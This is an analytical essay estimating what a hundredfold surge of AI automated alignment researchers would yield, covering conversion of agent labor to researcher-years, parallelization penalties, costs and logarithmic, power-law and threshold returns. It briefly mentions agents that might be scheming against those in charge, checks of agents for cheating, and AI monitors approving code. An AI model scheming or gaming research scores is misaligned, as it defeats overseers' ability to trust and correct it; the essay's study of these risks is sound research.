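# Estimating the returns to a hundredfold surge in automated alignment research

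## The question and the terms it needs

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. People have done nearly all of it so far. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did a small part of this work with little human direction. The agents, called automated alignment researchers (AARs), proposed ideas, ran experiments, analyzed the results and shared their findings. In their paper on the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that thousands of AARs working in parallel could in principle reduce months of human research to hours.

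If a working year has 2,000 hours, a thousand AARs together put in half a working year every hour. That equals half a year of human research only if an hour of AAR work matches an hour of skilled human work and the project can be split into a thousand pieces that run at the same time. Even if both conditions hold, this calculation measures only effort, not how much closer the surge would bring anyone to AI systems that behave as intended.

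Wen and colleagues want AARs because they think the field has too few human researchers to pursue all its promising directions. Well-specified problems also take up time that researchers could spend on the vaguer, riskier ones where human judgment matters most.

There is real evidence that AARs can do the work, but it is limited to tasks where the agents had a score to improve. In the April experiment, nine AARs beat a human-tuned baseline on one problem. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported that AARs had improved benchmark scores on ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the April team deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are messier. Many of them are fuzzy tasks,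 which are research tasks with no clear, checkable measure of success.

A surge would probably not reach all alignment work evenly. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates empirical research (designing and running experiments, given some notion of the goal), conceptual research (working out what the goal is, how to reach it and how to measure it) and direct work on making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. He expects empirical research to be automated early and easily, since it needs nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers few verifiable signs of progress, and he considers benchmark design closer to conceptual work. So a hundredfold surge in "alignment research" could mean a hundred times as many experiments but a much smaller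 increase in the conceptual research needed to decide what they should measure.

### Why anyone expects to need a surge

The case for a rapid surge in alignment research starts from the possibility that AI may speed up AI research in general. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described two feedback loops in *AI for AI safety* (2025). In the capabilities loop, AI systems do the research that makes AI systems more capable, and each generation speeds up the development of the next. In the safety loop, AI systems that are already safe to use help people handle more capable ones. Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important part of the safety loop, but he also includes AI help with evaluating risks and with holding development back when it becomes dangerous. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

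Carlsmith worries about the case in which AI does the capabilities research while alignment research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. The people then run out of time, unless alignment turns out to need little work or the world slows AI development a great deal.

There is some reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research more than safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts which research areas AI will speed up tenfold first. Its author scored ten areas on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much the work depends on new insight, and combined the scores into a rating of how easily each area can be automated. The five capabilities areas averaged 6.45 out of 10 and the five safety areas 5.21. The gap is small for a model whose weights are one person's judgment after about a week of thought, and the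 author asks readers to take it lightly. One commenter objected to how the forecast treats task length, arguing that as AI systems improve, capabilities researchers will have to test them on tasks that last weeks or months, which will slow their feedback, while much alignment research could continue with tasks of minutes or hours.

For the safety loop to keep up, AI must at some point do alignment research about as well as people do. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls this milestone an "alignment MVP", a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike and which borrows the startup abbreviation for "minimum viable product". It means AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith argues for aiming at an alignment MVP because building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence,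 meaning an aligned AI far more capable than any human. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP, and would then have fast, plentiful help with the rest. People may also be able to build the MVP but never the superintelligence without its help. Even after reaching the MVP, people may still supervise and evaluate what the AI produces.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches how the work might then run. Many copies of one AI system, Agent N, work alongside human researchers on how to align its successor, Agent N+1. Each round ends with a calibrated probability that the successor isn't scheming (secretly working against the people in charge of it). Over successive rounds, people hand over a larger share of the research. The plan works only if the first agent isn't scheming and each jump in capability is small enough for the current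 agent to do the extra research its successor requires.

Carlsmith sees two ways that developers could fall short even with an alignment MVP. Perhaps no amount of research at top human level would be enough. Or some amount would be enough, but the developers don't get it done because they run out of time or put in too little compute, money or staff. He considers the second kind of failure extremely serious and says he has no fancy response to it. Judging how likely it is requires some idea of how much alignment progress a surge of a given size would produce.

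Some people reject the whole approach. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, think AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until someone makes a radical advance in alignment, and that people will need some form of cognitive enhancement to make it. If they are right, a surge of any size would achieve very little.

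### Effort, and a base case

The unit of effort here is the researcher-year, the work of one skilled human researcher in one year. A field's effort stock is all the researcher-years it has accumulated. Its yearly addition is the number of researcher-years it adds in one year. The surge factor is the number by which AI multiplies the yearly addition.

The idea of a hundredfold surge dates back to at least 2023, when Jan Leike said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that OpenAI would want AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. He said this would multiply research output by 10, 100 or 1,000. If AI does 99 of every 100 equal tasks, and takes no time over them, people can spend all their hours on the remaining one and get through a hundred times as much work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a scenario in which companies of 100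 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Both sources describe where automation might lead. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, their median guess was that AI had raised their own output about fourfold, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The estimate uses one set of invented numbers throughout. In the base case, a field has accumulated 5,000 researcher-years of work and adds 1,000 a year, and AI multiplies the yearly addition by 100 for one year. The numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow. They don't describe any actual field, so any result calculated from them is an illustration.

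In the surge year, the field adds 100,000 researcher-years, which raises its stock from 5,000 to 105,000. Without AI, it would have added 1,000 and the stock would have reached 6,000. A hundredfold surge in the yearly addition therefore produces a 21-fold rise in the stock, and confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make with this kind of estimate. The size of the rise depends on how much work the field has already done. If the stock had started at 50,000, the same surge would have raised it to 150,000, only three times its starting level.

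The base case assumes that a hundred times the researchers means a hundred times the effort. This is optimistic, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. Economists often allow for this with a parallelization penalty, λ (lambda), an exponent below 1 that makes n times the researchers count as only n^λ times the effort. A hundred times the researchers would count as ten times the effort if λ is 0.5, and about forty times if λ is 0.8.

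### Three returns curves

A returns curve relates a field's effort stock to the progress it has made. Progress in alignment is hard to quantify, but one can think of it as the sum of the problems the field has solved, each weighted by how much its solution helps. Three shapes of the curve matter here.

Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of the effort stock yields the same amount of progress. Going from 5,000 researcher-years to 10,000 yields as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, although the later doubling takes twice as much additional effort. Each additional researcher-year adds less than the one before, but it always adds something. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, proposed this as a rule of thumb for research fields made up of many different problems, on theoretical grounds that need closer examination. He limited it to "a reasonable range" of effort and warned that it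 can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

Under power-law returns, progress is proportional to the effort stock raised to a fixed exponent. If the exponent is 0.5, a field has to quadruple its stock to double its progress. If it is 1, progress is proportional to effort. Any exponent between 0 and 1 gives diminishing returns, but they diminish more slowly in the long run than logarithmic returns. Each doubling of the stock multiplies total progress by the same factor instead of adding the same amount, so later doublings bring larger gains than earlier ones. This makes a power law much more hopeful than a logarithm for a very large surge.

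Under threshold returns, almost nothing is gained until effort passes a certain level, and then the problem is solved. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses a strict version of this to model one-off problems, such as proving a mathematical conjecture. In that model, the problem is solved once the resources put into it reach some quantity D, and not at all before. Nobody knows D in advance, often not even to the nearest power of ten. Someone who assigns probability to many possible values of D will expect the chance of success to rise smoothly with effort, even though the actual outcome is all or nothing. A smooth forecast for alignment therefore does not prove that the problem will be solved gradually.

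These curves can be hard to tell apart using past data. A logarithm and a power law with a small exponent look much the same while a field grows by a factor of two or three, and a threshold that the field hasn't reached has little effect on its results so far. The range of the data, meaning the span of effort levels used to fit the curve, therefore matters. If all the observations in the base case came from stocks below 5,000, using the fitted curve to predict progress at 105,000 would mean extrapolating far outside that range, where the candidate curves can give very different predictions.

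### The steps of the estimate

An estimate of what the surge buys has to go through the following steps, roughly in this order.

1. Convert AI labor into researcher-years, with allowance for its quality and for the parallelization penalty.
2. Work out what would make returns logarithmic, and whether alignment research fits the description.
3. Put the base case through each of the three curves and compare the answers.
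4. Check how far the historical record of research fields reaches, and how far beyond it a surge would go.
5. Look at experiments in which researchers scaled up AI research effort on purpose.
6. Find the limits on speed that slow growth never exposed. Sequential steps are the obvious candidate: a sequential step is a piece of research that cannot start until an earlier one has finished, and extra AARs do nothing to shorten the wait.
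7. Allow for the cost of checking what the AARs produce, which is highest for fuzzy tasks.
8. Ask which decisions would come out differently under different curves, since an uncertainty that changes no decision can be left alone.
9. Judge how much of the resulting estimate the evidence can actually support.

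## Converting AI labor into research effort

The base case needs 100,000 researcher-years of work in a single year, nearly all of it from AARs. If each AAR works at human speed, is as good as a skilled researcher and never stops, it does about 4.4 researcher-years of work per year, since a year has 8,760 hours and a human works about 2,000 of them. The base case would then need about 23,000 AARs.

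Converting AI labor into research effort means multiplying four numbers: how many copies of the AI run at once, how fast each one works, how many hours it works, and how much an hour of its work is worth compared with an hour of a skilled human's. The product then needs a discount for duplication, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Of these inputs, only the number of copies is easy to estimate accurately.

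Even the hours of work are hard to estimate. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, Wen and colleagues logged 800 hours from nine AARs over five days, when nonstop work would have come to 1,080. With that much downtime, the base case needs about 31,000 AARs instead of 23,000. AAR-hours also count all elapsed time, not just active work. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, each method an AAR proposed took about 30 minutes to train, so the agents probably spent a good part of their time waiting.

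AI companies have started to publish figures on agent time. Gear Live (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's count for mid-August, agents logged about 3.1 workdays for every eight hours a human worked. Adding the human's own day gives roughly four times the labor, but this overstates the total because some of that day went into helping the agents. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

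### What an AAR-hour is worth

The best evidence that an hour of AAR work isn't worth a fixed fraction of an hour of human work comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contestants implied that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labor, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents on the same problem and looked for the budget at which people would have become more cost-effective. That budget was between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

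At $150 an hour, $3,000 buys 20 hours of human work, so the best of these agents were worth more than a person for small jobs and less for large ones. METR attributes this to agents finding only certain kinds of improvement, after which running them again doesn't help much. Stronger models have come out since, so the dollar figures are probably out of date. The pattern still matters for a surge, because a surge means running the agents many more times. A quality factor measured on a short task will be too high if the agents spend a year on related tasks.

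Quality also depends on how much computation each agent gets. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and run experiments, found that Claude Opus 5.0 did better the more tokens (units of text) it generated. One variant, which could not sit idle waiting for an experiment to finish until it had written 200,000 tokens, performed about as well as the newer Opus 5.5. A developer with a fixed supply of chips can therefore choose between running many AARs with little computation each and running fewer with more.

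*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this trade-off as C^γ × K, where C is the AI's capability, K is the amount of computation spent running it and γ (gamma) sets how much capability counts relative to quantity. The paper describes the link from capability to research effort as the hardest part of its model to measure. For some kinds of work, quantity may not make up for lower capability at all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the possibility that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius. If alignment has problems like that, a thousand mediocre AARs would contribute nothing to solving them, even if they do well on other problems.

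A practical base case uses a range of conversion rates and treats different kinds of work separately. If an AAR-hour is worth a quarter of a human hour and downtime is the same as in April, supplying 100,000 researcher-years takes more than 120,000 AARs.

### What it costs

The April run cost about $18,000, or $22 per AAR-hour, which Anthropic says covers tokens and model training. It doesn't cover the people who built the test problems, gave each AAR a starting direction and checked for cheating. Chen and colleagues report about $4 per AAR-hour, but that covers only the API charges for running the AAR. It excludes the GPU on which each AAR trained its models and, it seems, the separate evaluator and the AI monitors that had to approve each method's code. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

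So the two prices differ at least partly because they cover different costs. METR found that experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of its agent runs, though it thinks its setup was wasteful. If the same were true of the August study, the full price would be between $13 and $40 an hour, a range that includes the April figure.

At 2,000 hours per researcher-year, 100,000 researcher-years of AAR work would cost $4.4 billion at the April price and $0.8 billion at the August price. Human researchers at $150 an hour would cost $30 billion, if that many existed. This comparison assumes that an AAR-hour is worth a human hour. If it is worth a quarter as much, the same research would cost $17.6 billion at the April price, cutting the saving by about half.

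### How large the human field is

The size of a hundredfold surge depends on how many people do alignment research now. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked in technical AI safety at 67 active organizations, and about 500 more in areas such as policy and advocacy. The technical figure had grown by about 21% a year. The author estimated each organization's staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and describes the final numbers as intuitive guesses.

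The headcounts are probably too low. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 counted. Another noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upward since the previous edition, and inferred that the current total might be short by 50% to 100%. The author attributed part of the revision to the new edition's assumption that each organization always had its current number of staff, which inflates the figures for early years.

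Correcting for an undercount of that size gives 900 to 1,200 FTEs in 2025, so the base case's 1,000 researcher-years a year is about right. Its stock of 5,000 is also reasonable, since a field that has always grown by 21% a year has accumulated five to six times the researcher-years it added in the latest year. A different definition of the field could change both numbers considerably. The count includes AI security companies and forecasters but leaves out people at the large AI companies who work on safety some of the time.

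### The discount for working in parallel

The parallelization penalty λ reflects duplicated work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. If two teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models the rate of progress as proportional to R^λ, where R is the amount of research going on at one time.

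The table shows the base case for several values of λ, on the assumption that the whole factor of 100 comes from extra researchers working in parallel. Effort is measured relative to that of the 1,000 researchers already at work.

| λ | A hundredfold surge counts as | Effective researcher-years added | Effort stock afterwards | Rise in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5-fold | 2,500 | 7,500 | 1.5 times |
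| 0.4 | 6-fold | 6,300 | 11,300 | 2.3 times |
| 0.55 | 13-fold | 12,600 | 17,600 | 3.5 times |
| 0.7 | 25-fold | 25,100 | 30,100 | 6 times |
| 1 | 100-fold | 100,000 | 105,000 | 21 times |

Lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.4 reduces research effort as much as making every AAR a quarter as good, and the evidence doesn't rule out either value. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed 0.75 in their work on research productivity, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) follows them. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates and got an average of about 0.2. It also found some sign of publication bias, and higher estimates in studies that measured research by the labor that went into it. A surge multiplies labor, so 0.2 is probably too low here.

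Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a median estimate for λ of about 0.55 for the workforce changes AI companies are likely to see, and he considers 0.4 plausible. His reason for not going much lower is a useful check on any value of λ. At 0.4, 1,000 researchers get as much done as 100 researchers who work 2.5 times faster, which sounds reasonable. But they also get only as much done as one average researcher who works 16 times faster, which Greenblatt finds crazy. A λ of 0.4 can therefore be right for an increase from 100 researchers to 1,000 without being right for an increase from one to 1,000.

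If λ varies with the size of the workforce, a value that fits a field growing from 500 researchers to 1,000 may not hold from 1,000 to 100,000. Every row of the table uses a single λ for the whole increase, which is itself an extrapolation. λ could well fall as the workforce grows, and Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit to how many researchers can be useful at any moment.

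It is unclear whether λ should be higher or lower for AARs than for people. Copies of one model have highly correlated biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), three AI workers improving the same piece of software without separate assignments all wrote code for the same missing feature, and none of their attempts raised the score. The AARs in the August study could read one another's results on a shared forum, but 98% of the methods they proposed against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) used the same basic approach.

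Agents may converge on an approach because it works, so convergence isn't always waste. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely their AARs explored and how well they scored. AARs also have advantages over human teams. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones, without years of training, and can share code and logs. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

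Better organization can already recover some of the loss. Wen and colleagues got faster progress by giving each AAR a different, deliberately vague starting direction. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles wrote GPU programs that ran in 2% to 28% less time than those of agents exploring independently. So λ depends partly on how the agents are organized, and a value estimated from human research is only a starting point.

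### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Another way to judge the value of a very large workforce is to ask what a much smaller one would lack. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, does this with three imaginary AI companies. All three have the same total computing budget, measured in years of use of an H100 (a common AI chip), but they differ in how long they have to use it and in who does the work.

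| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

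NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company once it has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times faster. The factor of 50 already includes the AIs' ability to work around the clock, so multiplying by the extra hours would count them twice.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to get very little done in its week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could do the same work in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large on paper, so he expects at least a tenfold speed-up there, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would be hardly any faster, has to explain why additional labor would stop helping much at just the level human companies have now.

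Even the hopeful estimate, a 20-fold speed-up for AutomatedCorp, is modest relative to the labor involved. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many people working for 50 times as long, or 2,500 times the labor before any allowance for quality, all sharing the same computing budget. The authors also built in a heavy discount for parallel work by matching a fivefold cut in staff on one side with a fiftyfold increase on the other. They note that this roughly amounts to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. If the base case followed the same pattern, with a λ of 0.7 for the first fivefold increase and 0.3 for the rest, its hundredfold surge would count as a bit less than eightfold.

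The comparison has weak points. Greenblatt concedes that a week may be an unnaturally short time for people to get anything done, which would exaggerate SlowCorp's handicap. One commenter objected that AI research has adapted to its present ratio of people to chips. A company suddenly left with 625,000 chips per researcher would struggle for that reason alone, whereas one that had always operated at that ratio would have automated much more of its work. The commenter tried to imagine the second company but had no intuition about it. This objection is damaging because the argument relies so heavily on intuition.

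A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also raised the problem of duplication. The reader argued that a thousand AI research groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of coordinating them would grow faster than their number. The reader thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt and Lifland had set part of this problem aside by assuming that the AIs are varied enough to find the best ideas. A respondent answered that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster. Even with λ at 0.4, about the harshest value the respondent had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would still make research five times faster, and duplication would not reduce the fiftyfold gain from the workers' speed.

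### Faster researchers and more researchers

That answer depends on whether the added labor comes from faster researchers or from more of them, which is easy to miss once both are converted to researcher-years. A researcher who works ten times faster sees the result of one idea before starting on the next, whereas ten researchers who start at the same time can't see each other's results first, and some of them will duplicate work. So λ should apply to the number of copies and not to their speed.

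With λ at 0.4, a hundredfold surge made up entirely of extra copies counts as a sixfold increase in research effort. Ten times as many copies working at ten times the speed count as a 25-fold increase. The same number of researchers working 100 times faster would count as a 100-fold increase, at least for work that doesn't have to wait for experiments, since faster researchers don't make experiments run faster.

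Longer hours should be treated like greater speed, so λ applies only to the number of researchers. The 23,000 tireless AARs from the start of this section are 23 times as many as the 1,000 human researchers, and each works 4.4 times as long. At a λ of 0.4, they increase research effort about 15-fold, more than twice the increase the table gives for the same total of researcher-years. The table therefore gives a cautious estimate for the base case. A forecast of total AAR-hours is not enough to estimate research effort, which also depends on how many AARs work those hours.

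### Counting duplication twice

The other common error is to apply λ to a returns curve that already includes it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a standard model in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to S^λ ÷ A^β, where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and β (beta) sets how quickly further progress gets harder. When S and A both grow steadily, technology grows at λ/β times the rate of the research workforce. Past growth rates can therefore be used to estimate the ratio λ/β, but not λ or β separately.

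For the economy as a whole between 1930 and 2015, the paper cites a β of 3.1, assuming no duplication (λ = 1). With λ at 0.75, it uses a β of 2.4. The ratios λ/β are nearly the same, 0.32 and 0.31, as they should be, since both pairs describe the same history. Combining the 0.75 with the 3.1 gives 0.24, which is about a quarter too low. The 3.1 is high partly because it already includes the effects of duplication, so using it with a λ of 0.75 counts them twice.

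The same problem arises with a plot of a field's progress against its researcher-years. The curve flattens partly because researchers duplicated one another's work, so discounting the surge by λ before reading its returns off the curve counts duplication twice and underestimates those returns.

Dropping λ altogether is no better. The curve reflects only the duplication that occurs in a slowly growing workforce, since research effort grew by about 4.3% a year over the period behind those estimates. A hundredfold increase within one year would cause far more duplication. A consistent estimate would discount each past year's effort with the same λ, refit the curve to the discounted totals, and only then add the surge. For simplicity, the table above leaves the existing 5,000 researcher-years at face value. Earlier years should count for more because they had fewer researchers and so less duplication,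 and the rise in the stock should therefore be smaller than the table shows.

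## Why returns might be logarithmic

In the base case, the surge multiplies the effort stock by between 1.5 and 21, depending on λ. The resulting progress depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100. The three groups then take about 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years respectively. If all thirty problems matter equally, each group adds the same amount of progress but takes about ten times as much effort as the one before, so returns are logarithmic.

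Cotton-Barratt turns this pattern into what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, a name that predates his use of it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher built a theory of scientific progress on such a law in 1978, according to Wagner-Döbler's *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001). In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher later named the law after the historian Edward Gibbon.

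To derive the law, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties of a field's problems are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude (powers of ten), and that harder problems are worth the same on average as easy ones. He also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. Each order of magnitude then contains about the same number of problems, with about the same total benefit, but takes ten times as much effort to work through as the one below it. The same holds on a finer scale, so each doubling of effort yields about the same benefit.

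The result depends on the assumption that benefit is unrelated to difficulty. Suppose instead that a problem 100 times harder is worth ten times as much, so benefit grows as the square root of difficulty. The hardest problems solved so far then account for most of the field's progress. Their difficulty rises in proportion to total effort, so progress grows as the square root of effort, a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The same power law appears if all problems are worth the same but there are ten times as many at each order of magnitude of difficulty as at the one below. If the easiest breakthroughs are the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt thinks they sometimes are, returns are worse than logarithmic and progress approaches a ceiling.

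In alignment, the benefit of a result may well be related to how hard it is to find. So far, AARs have reduced kinds of misbehavior that people already know how to measure. A reliable way to tell whether a highly capable AI is scheming would be worth much more, and is presumably much harder to find. If that pattern is general, a logarithm underestimates the returns to a surge. But most of the benefit may instead come from easily found methods that work well enough on most systems, in which case a logarithm overestimates the returns.

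### The order in which researchers take on problems

The derivation so far assumes that researchers know how difficult each problem is but not what it is worth, so they solve the easiest problems first. Cotton-Barratt also considers researchers who know everything about their problems, who would start with those that have the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. As long as benefits vary less than difficulties, these ratios also range over several orders of magnitude, and the same argument gives roughly logarithmic returns, though perhaps over a different range of effort. In a third case, researchers know nothing about their problems, so they split their resources equally among all of them and work on them in parallel. He expects real fields to fall between these last two cases.

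His numerical example has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest has a difficulty of 1 and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest has a difficulty of 125. Solving them all takes 2,610 units of effort. He gives 2,484, which leaves out the hardest problem. Because the benefits are equal, the problem with the best ratio is always the easiest one left. The parallel figures below are his, and the others are calculated from the same set-up.

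| Effort spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

When researchers take the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort between 100 and 1,600 units solves 13 or 14 more problems, so returns are very close to logarithmic. When they work on problems in parallel, progress is slower at first and then catches up. After 200 units of parallel work, almost 90% of the effort has gone into problems that are still unsolved, and later effort builds on it. Doubling from 500 to 1,000 units solves 20 more problems, and doubling again to 2,000 solves another 23. If returns were logarithmic, an extra unit of effort would solve half as much at 2,000 units as at 1,000, but with parallel work the amount falls only by a factor of about 1.4.

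Part of the reason is that as researchers solve problems, they have fewer left to divide their effort among. If the example has 200 problems instead of 100, which widens the range of difficulties, the factor is 1.9 and returns are nearly logarithmic again. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the effect matters much in practice, because more work in a field usually increases the number of questions people are working on. He suggests the classification of finite simple groups, a vast but finite project in mathematics, as a possible exception.

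A surge of AARs could also be an exception to logarithmic returns. Tens of thousands of agents that start at about the same time are closer to working in parallel than a human field that grew over decades. Their list of problems may also be unusually fixed, because people have to write the test problems and the scoring before the agents can begin. Returns would then diminish more slowly than under a logarithm until the list ran out.

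### One problem of unknown difficulty

Alignment may depend mostly on a single hard question, in which case averaging over many problems doesn't help. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a separate argument for such cases. One of its examples is the difficulty of writing down a concrete description of human values. The argument uses the threshold model, so the curve comes entirely from not knowing D, the effort a solution takes.

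He suggests a test for this kind of ignorance: there is no difficulty X for which one would give more than a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X. Someone that uncertain should have a fairly smooth and wide spread of belief on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt approximates it with a flat box, which gives every order of magnitude between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y the same probability. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance of having solved the problem by the time total effort reaches z is then

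ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

If x is 100 researcher-years and y is a million, each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. A box must span at least 3.3 orders of magnitude to pass the 30% test, and under this model a doubling within such a box adds at most about 9 points, before accounting for any work already done.

Work already done without success rules out the low values of D. Suppose the field in this example has spent 10,000 researcher-years and failed. That rules out the lower half of the distribution and moves its probability to the upper half, so the next doubling adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 7.5. But people usually learn more than the fact that the work failed. Cotton-Barratt notes that we can tell without a model that spending another $100 on fusion today won't produce a working reactor today.

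A person with no idea at all of the scale of the problem can't name an x or a y. Such a person needs a prior (a distribution of belief before any work) that has the same shape at every scale, and that has to be a power law. Updating it on z units of failed effort gives a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the problem is still unsolved when total effort reaches r is

(z/r)^α.

The shape parameter α sets how quickly success is likely to come. Cotton-Barratt sees no way to derive it from first principles and suggests estimating it from a broad set of solved problems. At any point, the next unit of effort has about an α/z chance of solving the problem. The log-uniform box also gives a chance proportional to 1/z at the start, so the two models roughly agree for small additions of effort.

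The Pareto distribution and a logarithmic line give different predictions for large additions. Under the Pareto distribution, each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure, so the gains get smaller. If the first doubling has a 10% chance of success (an α of about 0.15), ten doublings together have a 65% chance. A logarithmic line that adds 10 percentage points per doubling would reach 100% by then.

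Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed the Pareto model for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). MIRI's *New Paper* explains that they were forecasting when people will know clearly how much further progress AGI needs, which should happen before AGI itself arrives. Likewise, before a surge in alignment research completes any of the hardest parts, it might reveal how much work remains.

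A researcher-year can lose value even when nothing about the problem has changed. The reason is similar to one behind the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this tendency arises when the chance of ending falls over time, but also when that chance is constant but unknown. Similarly, each researcher-year could have the same chance of success as the last, and a long run of failures would still be evidence that the chance is small.

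The record of human failure is therefore weaker evidence about a surge of AARs than the formula implies. The 5,000 researcher-years already spent in the base case give some evidence of how quickly people solve alignment problems, but AARs may solve some of those problems much faster and never solve others. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that treating all resources as alike is a simplification, though he doubts that a more careful treatment would change expectations much. He is probably right about human labor, but I expect the difference to be large when almost all the workers are AI agents, so a forecast for the surge should be less certain than a Pareto update on human effort would suggest.

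Both models also assume that a solution exists. Someone who thinks this is 80% likely should multiply the chance of success by 0.8, and lower the 80% if attempts keep failing.

### Whether a surge would break the law

*Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) describes logarithmic returns as often reasonable "as a first approximation". Cotton-Barratt expects them in a whole field over a "reasonable range" of effort, but puts no number on that range. If λ is 1, the base case raises the effort stock 21-fold, or 4.4 doublings. Researchers who take the easiest problems first would then reach problems about 21 times harder than the hardest they can solve now. For returns to stay logarithmic, problems must be about as plentiful over that whole range of difficulty as they were before. The range is 1.3 orders of magnitude, which isn't extreme for a theory about fields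 whose problems span several. If λ is 0.4, the surge is only 1.2 doublings, so problems need to stay that plentiful over a much smaller range.

The logarithmic approximation is weakest near the beginning and end of a field. In the example with 100 problems, taken in order of difficulty, doubling the effort from 5 units to 10 solves only four more problems, while later doublings solve 13 or 14. Early returns are better than logarithmic because each doubling solves more problems than the last. Wagner-Döbler found that a square-root law fitted the early phases of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics better than a logarithm did. Alignment is a young field, and if it is still in such a phase, the first part of a surge would yield more than a logarithm implies. But several doublings in one year could move the field past that phase.

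Reaching the end of the field is a more serious risk for a surge than for ordinary growth, because it happens with so little warning. Suppose a field has used 200 units on the 100 problems, easiest first. It has solved almost half of them, and its returns so far have been steadily logarithmic. A 21-fold increase would take its total to 4,200 units when only 2,610 are needed, so about 40% of the added units would be left over. If the field had used only 50 units, the same 21-fold increase would have taken it from 25 solved problems to 81, leaving 19 unsolved.

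Alignment as a whole probably won't run out of problems, since each new generation of AI systems brings more of them, but the part that AARs can work on might. If a surge mainly multiplies experiments with a clear score, the only relevant problems are those for which someone has built a score, and a logarithm fitted to the whole field would overestimate the surge's returns.

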